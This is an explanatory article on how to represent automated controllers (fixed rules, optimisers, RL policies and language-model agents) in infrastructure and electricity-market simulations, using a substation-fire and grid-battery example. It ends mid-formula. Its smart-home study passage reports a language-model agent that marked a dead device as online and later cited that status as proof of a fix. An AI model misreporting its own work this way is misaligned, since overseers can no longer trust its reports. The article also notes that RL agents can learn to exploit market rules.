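# Representing AI-driven controllers and automated decision agents in infrastructure simulations

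## Infrastructure simulations and the automated decisions inside them

An infrastructure simulation is a computer model of the systems that deliver essential services, such as electricity, water, transport and goods, and of what happens to them when something breaks. Utilities, governments and researchers use these models to study questions they cannot safely test on a real city, such as which substation matters most or how long a hospital could run without mains water. Some models cover a single system, while multi-sector simulations join several so that a failure in one can spread to another.

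Infrastructure simulations developed around physical equipment and the people who ran it. Software now makes many of the operating decisions: it opens breakers, sets the output of power stations, reorders stock and picks routes, often with nobody approving the individual action. A simulation that leaves out this software can get a failure wrong even if it models every cable and pump correctly.

The running example is a fire at an electrical substation. The traffic signals that the substation feeds go dark, and a nearby warehouse loses power, so its conveyors stop and lorries queue at the gate. Accidents of this kind are ordinary. CityNews' *Power outage affecting large portion of downtown Toronto* (2026) describes a May 2026 fire at a transmission station that left up to 2,000 customers without power, and police told drivers to treat every intersection as a four-way stop. In December 2025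 a substation fire in San Francisco cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, according to Fortune (2025). Dawn's *San Francisco hit by major outage for several hours* (2025) reported that many traffic signals failed and many businesses shut for the day in the middle of the Christmas shopping season.

### The parts of a simulation

An infrastructure simulation is made of components, each with a state that changes over time. The substation, each signal and the warehouse are all components. *Persistent Geospatial Outage Scenario Construction for Interdependent Infrastructure Simulation* (Ganbold, Webster and Roy, 2026) gives every component one of three states: 2 for full operation, 1 for reduced operation and 0 for failure.

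A dependency is a rule that ties the state of one component to the state of another, so that a junction loses its lights when the substation loses power. Petit and Lewis (2016), in *Incorporating Logical Dependencies and Interdependencies into Infrastructure Analyses*, set out four classes. A warehouse that needs electricity has a physical dependency, and traffic signals that take their timings from a central computer have a cyber dependency. A telephone cable that runs past a burning warehouse has a geographic dependency on it. All other dependencies are logical, such as when a retailer hears about the fire and sends its lorries to another depot. Rinaldi, Peerenboom and Kelly (2001), in *Identifying, understanding, and analyzing critical infrastructure interdependencies*, the standard early paper on the subject, likened the logical class to a "control schema" linking agents in two infrastructures.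 Petit and Lewis attribute logical dependencies to human decisions and criticize analysts for rarely including them. Software now makes many of the kinds of decisions that they attributed to people in 2016.

The modeller starts the run with a disturbance by setting the substation to 0, and the simulation then applies its dependency rules. In the model that Ganbold and colleagues use, the program applies the rules repeatedly until no state changes. The result is a cascade, a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely.

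Infrastructure simulations advance in time steps, and the length of a step can strongly affect the results. In *Time granularity impact on propagation of disruptions in a system-of-systems simulation*, Dubaniowski and Heinimann (2021) built three small artificial networks for water, power and businesses, with 20 to 22 nodes each. They knocked out part of the water network and measured the damage to the businesses as a percentage of normal performance. Across 125 combinations of settings, the interval at which the three networks exchanged data explained more of the variation in damage than the size of the original failure did. They recommend keeping that interval below 1.13 times the expected recovery time.

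If sectors exchange data every *G* minutes and an outage of *R* minutes starts at a random moment, the chance that an exchange falls inside the outage is *R/G* whenever *G* is larger than *R*. With a 15-minute interval, a 10-minute outage has a two-in-three chance of reaching the other sectors, while a voltage dip lasting a tenth of a second has about a 1 in 9,000 chance. Electronic controllers react to dips that short, so a simulation with such a long interval will almost always miss their reaction unless the modeler adds it by hand.

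Finally, the modeller needs a number for the harm. Roy and Hylviu (2026), in *A Machine-Learning Surrogate for Component Criticality Ranking in Interdependent Power–Communication Networks*, use

S(F) = 1 − (1/T) · Σ O_t, summed over steps t = 1 to T,

where F is the set of components that fail at the start, T is the number of steps (ten in their work) and O_t is the average operability of all components at step t, from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means no lasting loss, and 1 means that everything stayed down.

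In a ten-step example, the substation, the signals and the warehouse count as three equal components. The substation is out for all ten steps. The signals have no battery, and the warehouse has one that lasts two steps. If a person or a program reconnects the signals and the warehouse through a neighbouring substation in time for step 7, the signals work for four steps and the warehouse for six. That makes 10 working component-steps out of 30, a loss of 0.67. If the same switching takes effect at step 3, the signals work for eight steps and the warehouse for all ten, which makes 18 out of 30 and a loss of 0.40. The fire, cables and battery are the same in both runs, so the difference in loss comes entirely from the switching decision.

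### Where the decisions sit

Five kinds of decision recur in these models.

| Decision | In the running example | Usual stand-in in older models |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatch | Which power stations and lines take over the load | A planner with full information who minimises cost |
| Protection | Whether a device disconnects itself when voltage falls | Instant failure once a limit is passed |
| Ordering | How much stock the warehouse requests next | A fixed recipe of inputs per unit of output |
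| Routing | Which streets the lorries take around dark junctions | An equilibrium in which no driver gains by switching |
| Trading | Who buys and sells power after the fire, and at what price | One price mechanism for the whole network |

The right-hand column contains fixed rules and idealised operators. *A framework for modeling interdependencies among households, businesses, and infrastructure systems* (Dubaniowski and Heinimann, 2020) combines both in one model. Each business follows a technology matrix, a table of how much of every input it needs to make one unit of output, which Dubaniowski and Heinimann call the agent's "brain". A price mechanism distributes goods to meet total demand at the lowest overall cost. If electricity becomes more expensive, water costs more to pump, which raises the price of electricity again because the power company needs water. The model captures that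 loop well, but it cannot represent a purchasing program that misinterprets the price rise and triples its order.

Infrastructure simulations have long left out explicit decision-makers. *A Review of Critical Infrastructure Protection Approaches* (2019) lists, among earlier tools, a Purdue University simulator that solves for a flow equilibrium across car traffic, urban freight and data. The cascade model of Ganbold and colleagues still has no decision-maker, only dependency rules, and they state that its results are not predictions for any particular utility.

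An idealised operator is adequate for many purposes. It gives a useful best case, for example, when the question is which power lines to strengthen so that traffic signals survive a rare storm, a problem that *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) finds researchers already working on. It is a poor guide when the decisions themselves go wrong, as they sometimes do. POWER's *THE BIG PICTURE (Infographic): Blackouts in 2025* (2026) sorts 15 major blackouts by cause and has a separate category for malfunctions of protection or control systems.

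### Controllers and policies

An automated controller is software or device logic that acts on an infrastructure system without a person approving each action. At every step it receives an observation *o*, which is the part of the system's state that its sensors and data feeds deliver, possibly late or with errors. It returns an action *a*: open this breaker, order fifty pallets. The policy, written π, is the mapping from one to the other:

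a = π(o)

A policy can be very simple. Suppose the warehouse's ordering program tops stock up to 100 pallets, counting those on the shelves and those already on order. Then π(o) = max(0, 100 − on hand − on order), so with 30 pallets on the shelves and 20 on order, the program orders 50.

Once the policy runs inside the simulation, its actions affect what it observes next, forming a closed loop. If *s* is the full state of the system and *d* is any outside disturbance, the next state is s′ = f(s, a, d), and the next observation comes from s′. The alternative is to replay recorded actions. Suppose the warehouse normally ships 50 pallets a day and orders 50, but ships nothing on the day of the fire. Replayed orders would bring in another 50 pallets that the warehouse cannot ship, whereas the closed-loop program observes that stock is still at 100 and orders none, so the supplier loses a day's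 sales even though it had no fire.

In that example a person wrote the rule. A learned policy has parameters that come from training instead, often the weights of a neural network. Reinforcement learning (RL) is one way to train it. After each action the controller receives a reward *r*, a number that scores the result, such as minus the cost of fuel minus a large penalty for every customer without power. Training adjusts the parameters θ by trial and error to raise the expected total

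J(θ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Trial and error on a live grid would mean real blackouts, so engineers usually train in a simulator. In many systems they also freeze the parameters before use. The reward has then done its work, and what goes into the field is a function that scored well on the situations it met in training.

Some learned models speed up the analysis but don't control anything in the system. Roy and Hylviu, for example, train a model to predict how bad a given combination of failures would be, which lets them screen cases about 158 times faster than by running the cascade simulation.

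### Four kinds of automated decider

**Fixed device logic** consists of thresholds and timers inside equipment. A relay, the device that signals a breaker to open, might disconnect a line if the current exceeds a set value for a set fraction of a second. This is the oldest kind and is used everywhere. In a recent case, data centres in northern Virginia disconnected from the grid together on 22 July 2026 after a transmission line failed. The local utility, Dominion Energy, said the centres' own control systems had moved them to backup power, according to *Data Center Alley Crisis Averted, But Sends A Huge Warning*, an Energy News Beat blog post relaying a local television report.

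**Optimisers** solve a problem afresh each time instead of choosing from a list of responses. They take the lowest-cost action that respects the limits, or π(o) = argmin c(a, o). Suppose a city needs 100 MW, station A can supply 60 MW at $20 per MWh, and station B can supply 80 MW at $50. The cheapest solution is 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B, for $3,200 an hour. If the fire halves what A's line can carry, the program switches to 30 MW from A and 70 MW from B, and the cost rises to $4,100 an hour. Grid operators have long used software of this type. PJM, which runs the largest grid in the United States, solves a much larger version about every five minutes to set the output of power stations, under the supervision of control-room staff. Anyone who has the costs, the limits and the input data can reproduce an optimiser's choice, which makes this kind of agent unusually easy to model, but outsiders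 seldom have all three.

**RL policies** have been used on real equipment, though mostly in trials. DeepMind and Google, working with the building-equipment firm Trane, reported in 2022 that an RL controller had run the cooling plant at two commercial sites in a live experiment with safety limits, cutting energy use by roughly 9% and 13%. Buildings warm up slowly, so there is more time to correct a cooling plant controller's mistakes than there would be on a transmission grid after a fault.

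**Language-model agents** are programs in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, receives a goal and a set of tools and then chooses which tool to use next. The observation is text and the action is a command. The model usually samples its output from a probability distribution, so the same observation can lead to different actions on different runs, and π(o) is a distribution over actions instead of the single action a relay gives. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs had the model Claude choose stock and set prices for a small office shop for about a month, and the shop lost money. The experiment involved real goods and customers, but on a far smaller scale than any supply chain.

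There is even less evidence for the grid. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of advanced AI and security in critical infrastructure, describes a hypothetical case in which a transmission operator uses a vendor's language-model assistant and receives a bad switching recommendation. A human operator accepts the recommendation before anything happens, so the assistant is not an automated controller in the sense used here, although an operator who accepts every recommendation under time pressure comes close to making it one.

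Real installations mix the four. In one mechanism that Thapa and colleagues list, a corrupted forecast leads to a dispatch error, then relays trip and the outage spreads. That chain involves a learned model, an optimiser and fixed device logic, so a simulation with only one of them would miss it.

### What makes them hard to model

The first obstacle is that modellers may not know how a controller will behave. To reproduce a relay, a modeller needs its threshold and timer. A learned policy may have millions of parameters, and even someone who has them all cannot tell from them what the controller will do in conditions unlike its training, such as a substation fire that has disabled half the sensors. Often the modeller does not have the parameters, because the vendor treats the logic as a trade secret.

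Automated systems that share software can also fail together. Suppose ten warehouses each have a 1% chance of a software stoppage on a given day. If the stoppages are independent, there is roughly a 10% chance that at least one warehouse stops and almost no chance that all ten do. If all ten run the same program and the fault lies in the program, the chance that all ten stop together is 1%. Average performance is the same in both cases, so a simulation that fits each warehouse separately will not show the difference. Thapa and colleagues warn that shared software and common models can create pathways "not visible in purely physical interdependency models". They concede that the evidence is sparse, as they could assign only 23 of the 226 sources in their survey to the spread of failures between systems. The mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured how large the danger is.

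The remaining difficulty is that automated controllers act much faster than people. A relay acts in a fraction of a second and a dispatch program in minutes, while a person has to notice an alarm, work out what it means and then respond. Requiring human confirmation can also cause delays. Waymo acknowledges in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that during the San Francisco outage its robotaxis sent so many confirmation requests at dark signals that a backlog formed. Older models mostly assume there are no such delays. In Dubaniowski and Heinimann's 2020 model, the price mechanism sets the flows for the entire network within a single step, which they propose to make 15 minutes long, and no one has to find out that there has been a fire.

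## Six ways to represent an automated controller

To simulate an automated controller, a modeller has to choose how to represent its policy. The options range from a one-line rule to a copy of the real software. Most of them give similar results in ordinary conditions but diverge in unusual ones, so the example here is a grid battery on a difficult evening.

The battery can deliver or absorb up to 100 MW and can store 200 MWh. At 5 pm it holds 100 MWh, and the price of electricity jumps from $50 to $500 per MWh. The price rises to $800 at 6 pm and returns to $50 at 7 pm. Also at 5 pm, the battery's telemetry (the measurements its controller relies on) freezes, so the controller keeps receiving a reading of 100 MWh no matter how much energy the battery has delivered. The figures are invented and ignore conversion losses.

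| Representation | Predicted output from 5 pm to 6 pm |
|---|---|
| Fixed rule or threshold | 100 MW for the whole hour, until the battery is empty |
| Optimiser standing in for the controller | 0 MW |
| Deployed code or trained network, run inside the simulation | 100 MW for five minutes, then 0 MW |
| Agent trained inside the simulation | 60 MW |
| Statistical imitation fitted to operating logs | 80 MW or 100 MW, depending on the type of fit |
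| Envelope model | Anything from charging at 100 MW to discharging at 100 MW |

### Rules and optimisers

A fixed rule turns thresholds on the observation directly into an action. With p as the price and Ê as the reported energy, the battery's rule might be

π(p, Ê) = 100 MW if p > $200 and Ê > 20 MWh, otherwise 0.

With a working meter, the battery would stop after 48 minutes and keep 20 MWh in reserve. The frozen reading never drops to 20 MWh, so the battery runs flat at 6 pm, and the rule keeps ordering 100 MW from the empty battery through the most expensive hour of the evening. A rule needs only its thresholds and timers, and it runs fast enough for a modeller to include thousands of devices. It can reproduce a simple relay exactly. Its results are misleading when the real software contains conditions missing from the model.

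An optimiser chooses the whole evening's schedule at once. It maximises revenue, Σ pₜ·aₜ·Δt, where aₜ is output in time step t and Δt is the length of the step, subject to −100 ≤ aₜ ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ Eₜ ≤ 200, where Eₜ is the stored energy. The resulting schedule holds all the stored energy at 5 pm and sells 100 MWh at 6 pm for $80,000, whereas the rule earned $50,000. This representation needs an objective, the limits and a price forecast. The schedule stays within the limits even at unprecedented prices.

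The stand-in often has better information than the real controller. In this case it used the simulator's true value for stored energy, so the frozen meter did not affect it, and it had a perfect forecast for 6 pm. With a forecast of $50 at 6 pm, it would have sold everything at 5 pm. A modeller who uses an optimiser should at least give it the same stale data and imperfect forecasts that the real controller would receive.

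### Running the controller itself

A modeller can also run the controller itself instead of describing it. The simulator passes observations to the deployed code or the trained network and carries out the action it returns. Suppose the battery's software has a check that the rule and the optimiser lacked, which shuts the battery down if the timestamp on the last meter message is more than five minutes old. The battery then delivers 100 MW for five minutes, about 8 MWh, and stops.

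Running the controller's actual software in the simulation preserves its bugs, undocumented conditions and any quirks of a learned policy. It needs the right software version and settings, plus simulated inputs that look like the real ones. If the simulator puts a fresh timestamp on each repeated reading, the check for stale data never triggers and the same code drains the battery. If the simulator advances in 15-minute steps, it can't show a five-minute shutdown at the right time.

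*Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems* (Liu and Tian, 2026) reports an experiment that helps show how much it matters if an idealised planner replaces a trained network. The controller uses a neural network to predict, five steps ahead, what each available action would do to a simulated grid of 14 substations that has just lost one or two components. It takes the action it predicts to be safest, observes the result and repeats. A benchmark planner chooses from the same actions but tests each one by running the simulator.

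Over 90 episodes, the grid failed in 12.2% under the network and 11.1% under the planner, a difference of one episode. Without control it failed in 53.3%. But the planner intervened 8.94 times per episode, against 4.48 for the network, and moved about two and a half times as much generation (77 MW against 32 MW on average). A modeller who swapped one for the other would get nearly the right failure rate but badly misjudge the burden on power stations. The experiment covers one small test grid, so the ratio may not carry over to larger ones.

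### Training an agent inside the simulation

When there is no controller to run, for example because the battery is still being designed or the market doesn't operate yet, the modeller can write a reward function and train a policy by RL inside the simulator. *Sizing of Battery Considering Renewable Energy Bidding Strategy with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for a battery at the design stage, choosing its size and bidding policy together. *Assessing Long-Term Electricity Market Design for Ambitious Decarbonization Targets* (2025) does the same for whole market designs, with many learning agents. Published environments such as Grid2Op, the simulator that Liu and Tian used, save the modeller from building a grid model from scratch.

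Suppose the agent trained on prices between $20 and $150, where one price rise often led to another. It learned to hold some energy back, so at $500 it sells 60 MW. At 6 pm the battery holds 40 MWh but the reading is still 100 MWh, so the agent orders 100 MW and the battery runs out after 24 minutes. In training the reading always fell when the battery discharged, so the agent never encountered a stuck reading. Training again from a different random starting point might have produced an agent that sells 90 MW at $500.

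Training an agent with reinforcement learning (RL) preserves strategic behaviour, because the agent can find profitable tricks that the modeller hadn't thought of, including ways to exploit a badly written market rule. But the simulation shows what an agent could learn in one simulator under one reward, which may be very different from how a particular company's installed controller behaves. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) proposes a way to assess whether RL-based simulations of electricity markets are valid.

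### Imitating the operating logs

A statistical imitation is a function fitted to recorded pairs of observation and action. It requires logs but not access to the software, so it is the natural choice for an outsider. Suppose the logs cover prices from $20 to $80 and show the battery delivering 2 MW for every dollar above $40. A straight line fitted to those points gives 80 MW at $80 and 920 MW at $500, which the modeller has to cap at 100 MW. A fit that copies the most similar recorded case gives 80 MW at $500. The modeller can't tell from the logs which is right. Neither fit responds to the frozen meter, because the meter worked on every recorded day.

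Fitting a decision problem instead of a curve makes extrapolation less arbitrary. *Predicting Strategic Energy Storage Behaviors* (2023) assumes that the battery's owner solves a private optimisation whose parameters Θ include power limits, energy limits, efficiency and the owner's own cost of using the battery. The grid operator has only N past pairs of prices and responses, and chooses Θ to minimise

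L = (1/N) Σ ( ‖c*ᵢ − cᵢ‖² + ‖d*ᵢ − dᵢ‖² ),

where cᵢ and dᵢ are the recorded charging and discharging in case i, and the starred values are what the assumed optimisation would have done at the same prices. *Perturbed Decision-Focused Learning for Modeling Strategic Energy Storage* (2024) takes a regulator's point of view and infers the hidden reward behind past decisions, then uses it to predict later ones. Both methods give the modeller a reason for what the battery does at $500. They still inherit the optimiser's weakness if the real software has a fault response that the assumed problem leaves out.

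### The envelope model

An envelope model makes no guess about the policy. It allows the controller any action within its physical and permitted limits and looks for the sequence that does the most harm:

worst case = max H(a), over all a with −100 ≤ aₜ ≤ 100 and 0 ≤ Eₜ ≤ 200,

where H measures the harm, for example the number of customers without power. For a grid that is short of electricity and at its shortest at 6 pm, the worst the battery can do is sit idle until 6 pm and then charge at 100 MW for an hour. The optimiser had it delivering 100 MW in that hour, so the two predictions differ by 200 MW, roughly the output of a small power station.

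This approach needs little data, since the limits are usually on the equipment's nameplate. Logs are a poor substitute because they don't show limits the battery never reached. Deciding which limits still hold is harder. The permitted minimum of 20 MWh does not constrain the battery this evening, because the software that enforces it depends on the frozen meter.

Envelope models can mislead because they give no probabilities. The worst sequence may require a fault that has never happened and never will. With ten such batteries, the envelope allows 1,000 MW of extra demand at the worst moment. That is a serious scenario if all ten run the same software and a very unlikely one if they don't, but the envelope is the same in both cases.

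### Frozen policies, learning policies and the Lucas critique

If a representation has fitted or trained parameters θ, the modeler also chooses whether they change during the run. A frozen policy keeps θ fixed, while a learning policy updates it as rewards arrive, in steps such as θ ← θ + α·g, where g is the direction that would have raised the reward and α sets the step size.

A frozen policy is the right choice for simulating the battery over one evening, unless the real controller updates itself within hours. Freezing also keeps runs comparable, because the controller can't have learned anything between them. It looks less sensible over a five-year study, since a frozen policy would drain the battery at 6 pm in every price spike, which no owner would accept. A reasonable compromise is to freeze the policy between scheduled retraining dates, if the modeller knows roughly when the owner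 retrains.

The classic argument about fitted behaviour comes from economics. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised models of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ),

where y is the state of the economy, x is government policy, ε is a random shock and θ is a set of fitted numbers that describe how people and firms behave. Economists estimated θ from past data and then changed x to compare policies. Lucas objected that θ comes out of decisions, and that people decide partly on the basis of the policy they expect. If λ describes the policy rule, the fitted numbers are really θ(λ), and a new rule changes the quantities that the modeller was holding fixed.

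Lucas's example of an investment tax credit shows how large the error can be. Firms that expect the credit to be permanent have no reason to hurry, while firms that expect it to disappear buy equipment now. Lucas assumed a cost of capital of 14% and depreciation of 15% a year, with a credit that stays off for five years on average and then on for one. Switching it on raises the desired stock of equipment about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, because that method treated every credit as permanent. With very frequent and very brief credits, the ratio is about 7.

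The same thing can happen to the battery. Suppose the market caps prices at $1,000, the current price is $500, and there is a 10% chance that the price hits the cap in the next hour and a 90% chance that it falls to $50. Holding a megawatt-hour is worth 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 50 = $145, so the owner sells. The regulator then raises the cap to $5,000. Holding is now worth 0.1 × 5,000 + 0.9 × 50 = $545, so the owner waits. An imitation fitted to logs from the old market still predicts a sale at $500, however accurate it was before the change. Lucas also argued that good short-term forecasts are no evidence that a model can compare policies.

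A tenfold price jump is not necessarily a change of regime in this sense. According to *Local projections identify the same policy counterfactuals as empirical and structural models* (2024), the distinction depends on whether people see a change as a disturbance within a stable regime or as something that alters their decision rules. If spikes like this one already occur every summer, the fitted behaviour may hold. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites Leeper and Zha's argument that the public can take a long time to notice a modest policy change, which would also leave fitted behaviour usable for a while.

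That reassurance applies only partly to software. An optimiser that reads the price cap from a settings file changes its behaviour the day somebody edits the file. A frozen network behaves as before until its owner retrains it, and then its behaviour may change suddenly. A modeller studying a rule change therefore needs to know what kind of software the controller uses, as well as how large the change is.

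The reach of the critique is still disputed. *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) argues that Lucas overstated it by presenting the estimation problem as impossible in principle. Lucas allowed that economists could estimate θ(λ) when policy follows a stable, well-understood rule. For the battery, that would require logs from several different price caps, which few modellers will have. Adding feedback to the model does not solve the problem by itself, because Lucas was already criticising dynamic models, as the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out.

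A more practical remedy is to keep the physics and the policy separate in the simulation. Xu (2026), in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, writes the next state as G(x, π(x), ε), where G describes how the system works and π is the policy. Someone who has learned G alone can insert a new policy, whereas a model fitted to both together becomes inaccurate once the policy changes. In Xu's tests on simulated economies, learned models matched familiar states, but their errors grew up to about 40 times larger after extreme shocks. Training them on data that a structural model generated for rare states roughly halved those errors. The structural model also supplied the correct answers in these tests, which gave it a built-in advantage. The separation is easy for a battery, because G is little more than the rule that stored energy falls by the amount delivered.

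### Language-model agents as distributions

*Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) suggests that language-model agents are less exposed to Lucas's critique because they can reason about a changed environment instead of following a fixed rule. That is plausible, but they don't do it reliably. In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (2026), Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez put nine language models in charge of simulated homes before, during and after a power cut. For half of the 810 runs, an optimisation program had rewritten the agents' instructions, and the new instructions banned charging the electric car while it was powering the house. One agent kept following the ban after mains power returned and left the car uncharged.

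A modeller also can't learn such an agent's policy from a single run, because the policy is a distribution over actions. Suppose a hundred runs of a language-model agent at 5 pm produce this:

- in 60 runs it discharges at 100 MW
- in 25 it writes a fault report about the meter and leaves the battery idle
- in 10 it discharges at 50 MW
- in 5 it confuses the sign and charges at 100 MW.

The average is 60 MW, which the agent never chose. If the grid needs at least 50 MW from the battery, a simulation that uses the average shows no shortfall, but the agent falls short 30% of the time.

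Some of the agents that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez tested failed to act. One model responded to a disaster alert by drafting a software bug report, and another recommended charging the car before the outage but didn't charge it. With the original instructions, agents fixed between 20% and 96% of faults after the outage, depending on the model. With the rewritten instructions, one of the best models met 62% of critical demand during the outage, down from 84%, and kept more charge in the car. A representation therefore has to specify the prompt as well as the model. The random seeds also set the starting charge and the faults, so the results can't show how much the agents vary under identical conditions.

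Researchers have measured how much agents vary on identical inputs in other kinds of work. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks in a single attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, repeated 19 office-type tasks ten times on six models. On a scale where 1 means identical, the sequence of tools scored 0.87 and the arguments that the agents passed to those tools scored 0.69. The varying arguments did little harm in those tasks, since, for example, a contact search for "alice" still finds Alice. An agent controlling a battery would pass the number of megawatts as an argument, so similar variation could change how much the battery charges or discharges.

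Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services give varying answers even when the model's temperature, which controls how randomly it picks each word, is set to zero. The main reason, according to a passage that Willison (2025) quotes, is that the services process requests in batches whose size depends on how busy they are. If so, the battery's controller could act differently depending on how many other people were using the service at 5 pm.

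Giving the agent a conventional solver narrows the distribution of its results. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026) compared agents with and without a solver for charging electric vehicles. Language models on their own left 209 to 265 kWh of demand unmet and broke the site's power limit, while the agent with a solver kept the solver's result in every case tested. In *GridMind* (2025), all the language models reached a correct solution on a standard test grid once they could call a solver, but their solution times varied. A modeller could represent such an agent as an optimiser with a random delay.

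The number of runs depends on how rare an error the modeller wants to catch. For a 95% chance of seeing an action of probability p at least once, the modeller needs n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) runs, which is 59 runs for an error with a 5% probability and 299 for one with a 1% probability. Each run should cover the entire evening, because the agent's action at 5 pm changes what it observes at 6 pm. Each run should also let the agent alter its own data. In the smart-home experiment, one agent sent a message marking a dead device as online and later treated that status as proof that it had fixed the device.

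Cost explains why so few studies do this. *RestoreBench* (2026), a test of agents that repair failed grid calculations, ran each configuration once and still spent about $978 on model fees. At the same prices, 59 repetitions would cost about $58,000. Similar averages from two or three runs are weak evidence that an agent behaves consistently, since *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that two runs can have almost the same success rate and still disagree on many individual tasks. In a cascade, the outcome can depend more on which devices the agent fails to restore than on how many.

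### Matching the representation to the question

A representation that works for one question can fail badly on another. The cascade predictor that Roy and Hylviu trained ranks failure combinations well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.849 (1 would be perfect). Yet only 36.5% of the cases it places in the worst 5% belong there, so it is useful for screening combinations but unreliable for identifying the worst ones.

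Errors in the size of a prediction matter less when ranking safeguards. In one of Liu and Tian's episodes, the network predicted that reconnecting a line would leave the grid's most heavily loaded line at 173% of its limit. The true figure was 87%, but the network correctly ranked reconnection first of the eight options.

Ranking can also go wrong because a safeguard looks worthless in any representation that can't reproduce the fault it guards against. In the battery example, a second meter would add nothing with the optimiser, which never used the first one, but with the fixed rule it would preserve the 20 MWh reserve.

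| Question | Representation that suits it | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| What does the controller cost or earn in a typical month? | Imitation fitted to logs, or an optimiser if the objective is known | The market rules are the same as in the logs |
| What is the worst it could do? | Envelope model | Which limits still hold when telemetry or software fails |
| Which safeguard helps most? | Deployed code or trained network, with the same disturbances for every safeguard | The simulated inputs reproduce the fault |
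| Will a simple protective device disconnect? | Fixed rule | The time step is shorter than the device's timer |
| What happens after a change in market rules? | Optimiser solved again, or agents trained again, under the new rules | Results agree across several training runs |
| How often will a language-model agent get it wrong? | The same model and prompt, sampled repeatedly | There are enough runs to catch rare errors |

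## Simulations that contain reinforcement learning agents

Economists put learning traders into simulated electricity markets well before neural networks became the usual tool. In the 1990s governments were replacing electricity monopolies with auctions, and nobody knew how well a proposed auction would hold up against a few large companies trying to game it. Nicolaisen, Petrov and Tesfatsion (2001) built an artificial auction to test this in *Market Power and Efficiency in a Computational Electricity Market*. In each round, buyers and sellers name their prices. A clearinghouse pairs the highest bid with the lowest ask, then the next highest with the next lowest, and so on. It sets each pair's price halfway between the bid and the ask, so a bid of $9 and an ask of $5 produce a trade at $7 per MWh.

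Each trader learns only from its own profits. It has a list of K possible prices and a propensity q for each, and it picks price k with probability q_k / Σ q. If it offers price k′ and earns a profit R, it updates its propensities:

q_k′ ← (1 − r)·q_k′ + (1 − e)·R

q_k ← (1 − r)·q_k + e·q_k / (K − 1), for every other price k,

where r sets how fast the trader forgets and e how much it keeps experimenting. Suppose there are three prices with a propensity of 100 each, r is 0.1 and e is 0.2. A profit of 50 raises the chosen price to 130 and leaves the other two at 100, so the chance of picking it again goes from 33% to 39%. If the trader finds no partner and earns nothing, the propensity drops to 90 and the chance to 31%.

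The economists Roth and Erev designed the original version of this rule to match how people learn in laboratory games. In their version, a profit of zero shrank every propensity by the same proportion. This left the probabilities unchanged, so a trader could keep offering prices that had no chance of being accepted. Nicolaisen and colleagues first reported that they had used the original rule, but later discovered that their code contained a small modification that happened to fix the problem. A model rebuilt from their first description would therefore have had traders that learned differently.

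The study covered nine markets, each under three settings of the learning parameters. The markets had three or six traders on each side, and buying capacity was half, equal to or double selling capacity. The traders captured most of the possible gains from trade. Under all three settings, which side earned more than it would have under perfect competition depended on the market's structure, and the side that the pricing rule disfavoured could not overcome its disadvantage by learning. None of the traders considered how a rival might react to its next price, so the study could not show what more far-sighted traders would do.

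Tesfatsion's group at Iowa State University later built AMES, an open-source test bed that places the market on a transmission grid, so prices differ by location. Generators in AMES adjust their offers daily using a rule from the same Roth–Erev family. *Learning agents in an artificial power exchange* (Guerci and Ivaldi, 2008) uses such agents to compare individual prices for each trade with a single price for everyone.

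These studies examine what happens to a system once learning agents operate in it. Most recent research on RL in grid operation addresses the more basic question of whether a learning agent can run the system at all. The two kinds of study are easy to confuse because their simulations look alike. But an agent that keeps failing in the simulator mainly shows that the task is hard, and reveals little about the risk to a real grid, because nobody would install such an agent.

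### Grid2Op and RL2Grid

Grid2Op is an open-source grid simulator from RTE, the company that runs France's high-voltage network. It is used in Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN), a series of competitions for programs that must keep a simulated grid working. Many entrants combined RL with hand-written rules, but each team chose its own inputs and short list of actions, which made the results hard to compare. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) turned the simulator into a standard test, with help from grid operators in France, Britain and Germany.

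An episode in RL2Grid is a month of operation in five-minute steps, or about 8,000 decisions. At each step the agent observes the output of every generator, the demand at every load point, the flow on each line as a fraction of its limit, and which lines are in a cooldown period and may not be switched. Depending on the task, it may also observe the current wiring of the substations, the next planned maintenance and the charge in the batteries.

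The agent acts in one of two ways. In a topology task, it connects or disconnects a line, or moves a line, generator or load between a substation's two busbars, the conductors that the substation's equipment connects to. Splitting a substation this way changes the paths the current can take and can relieve an overloaded line at almost no cost. In a redispatch task, the agent changes the output of power stations, cuts back wind and solar farms, and charges or discharges batteries. These changes cost money, partly because plant owners expect compensation.

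The number of possible wirings grows very quickly with the size of a substation. A substation with four lines, two generators and one load allows 55 rearrangements, and a single large substation can allow more than 65,000. RL2Grid therefore offers its topology tasks in levels of difficulty. Marchesini and colleagues used 72 hours of simulation to rank actions by how long the grid survived them, and the easiest level contains only the top 50. The 14-substation grid has two levels, and six other versions, with 36 or 118 substations, have five each, which makes 32 topology tasks. Each of the seven versions also has one redispatch task, for a total of 39 tasks.

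Every version includes scheduled maintenance. Some also include an "opponent", a part of the simulator that disconnects a random line without warning, as a storm might. The simulator disconnects any line that stays overloaded for more than two steps, which pushes the flow onto other lines and can start a cascade. The episode ends if the grid fails to meet demand or splits into separate pieces.

The reward at each step is

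R = α·R_survive + β·R_overload + η·R_cost.

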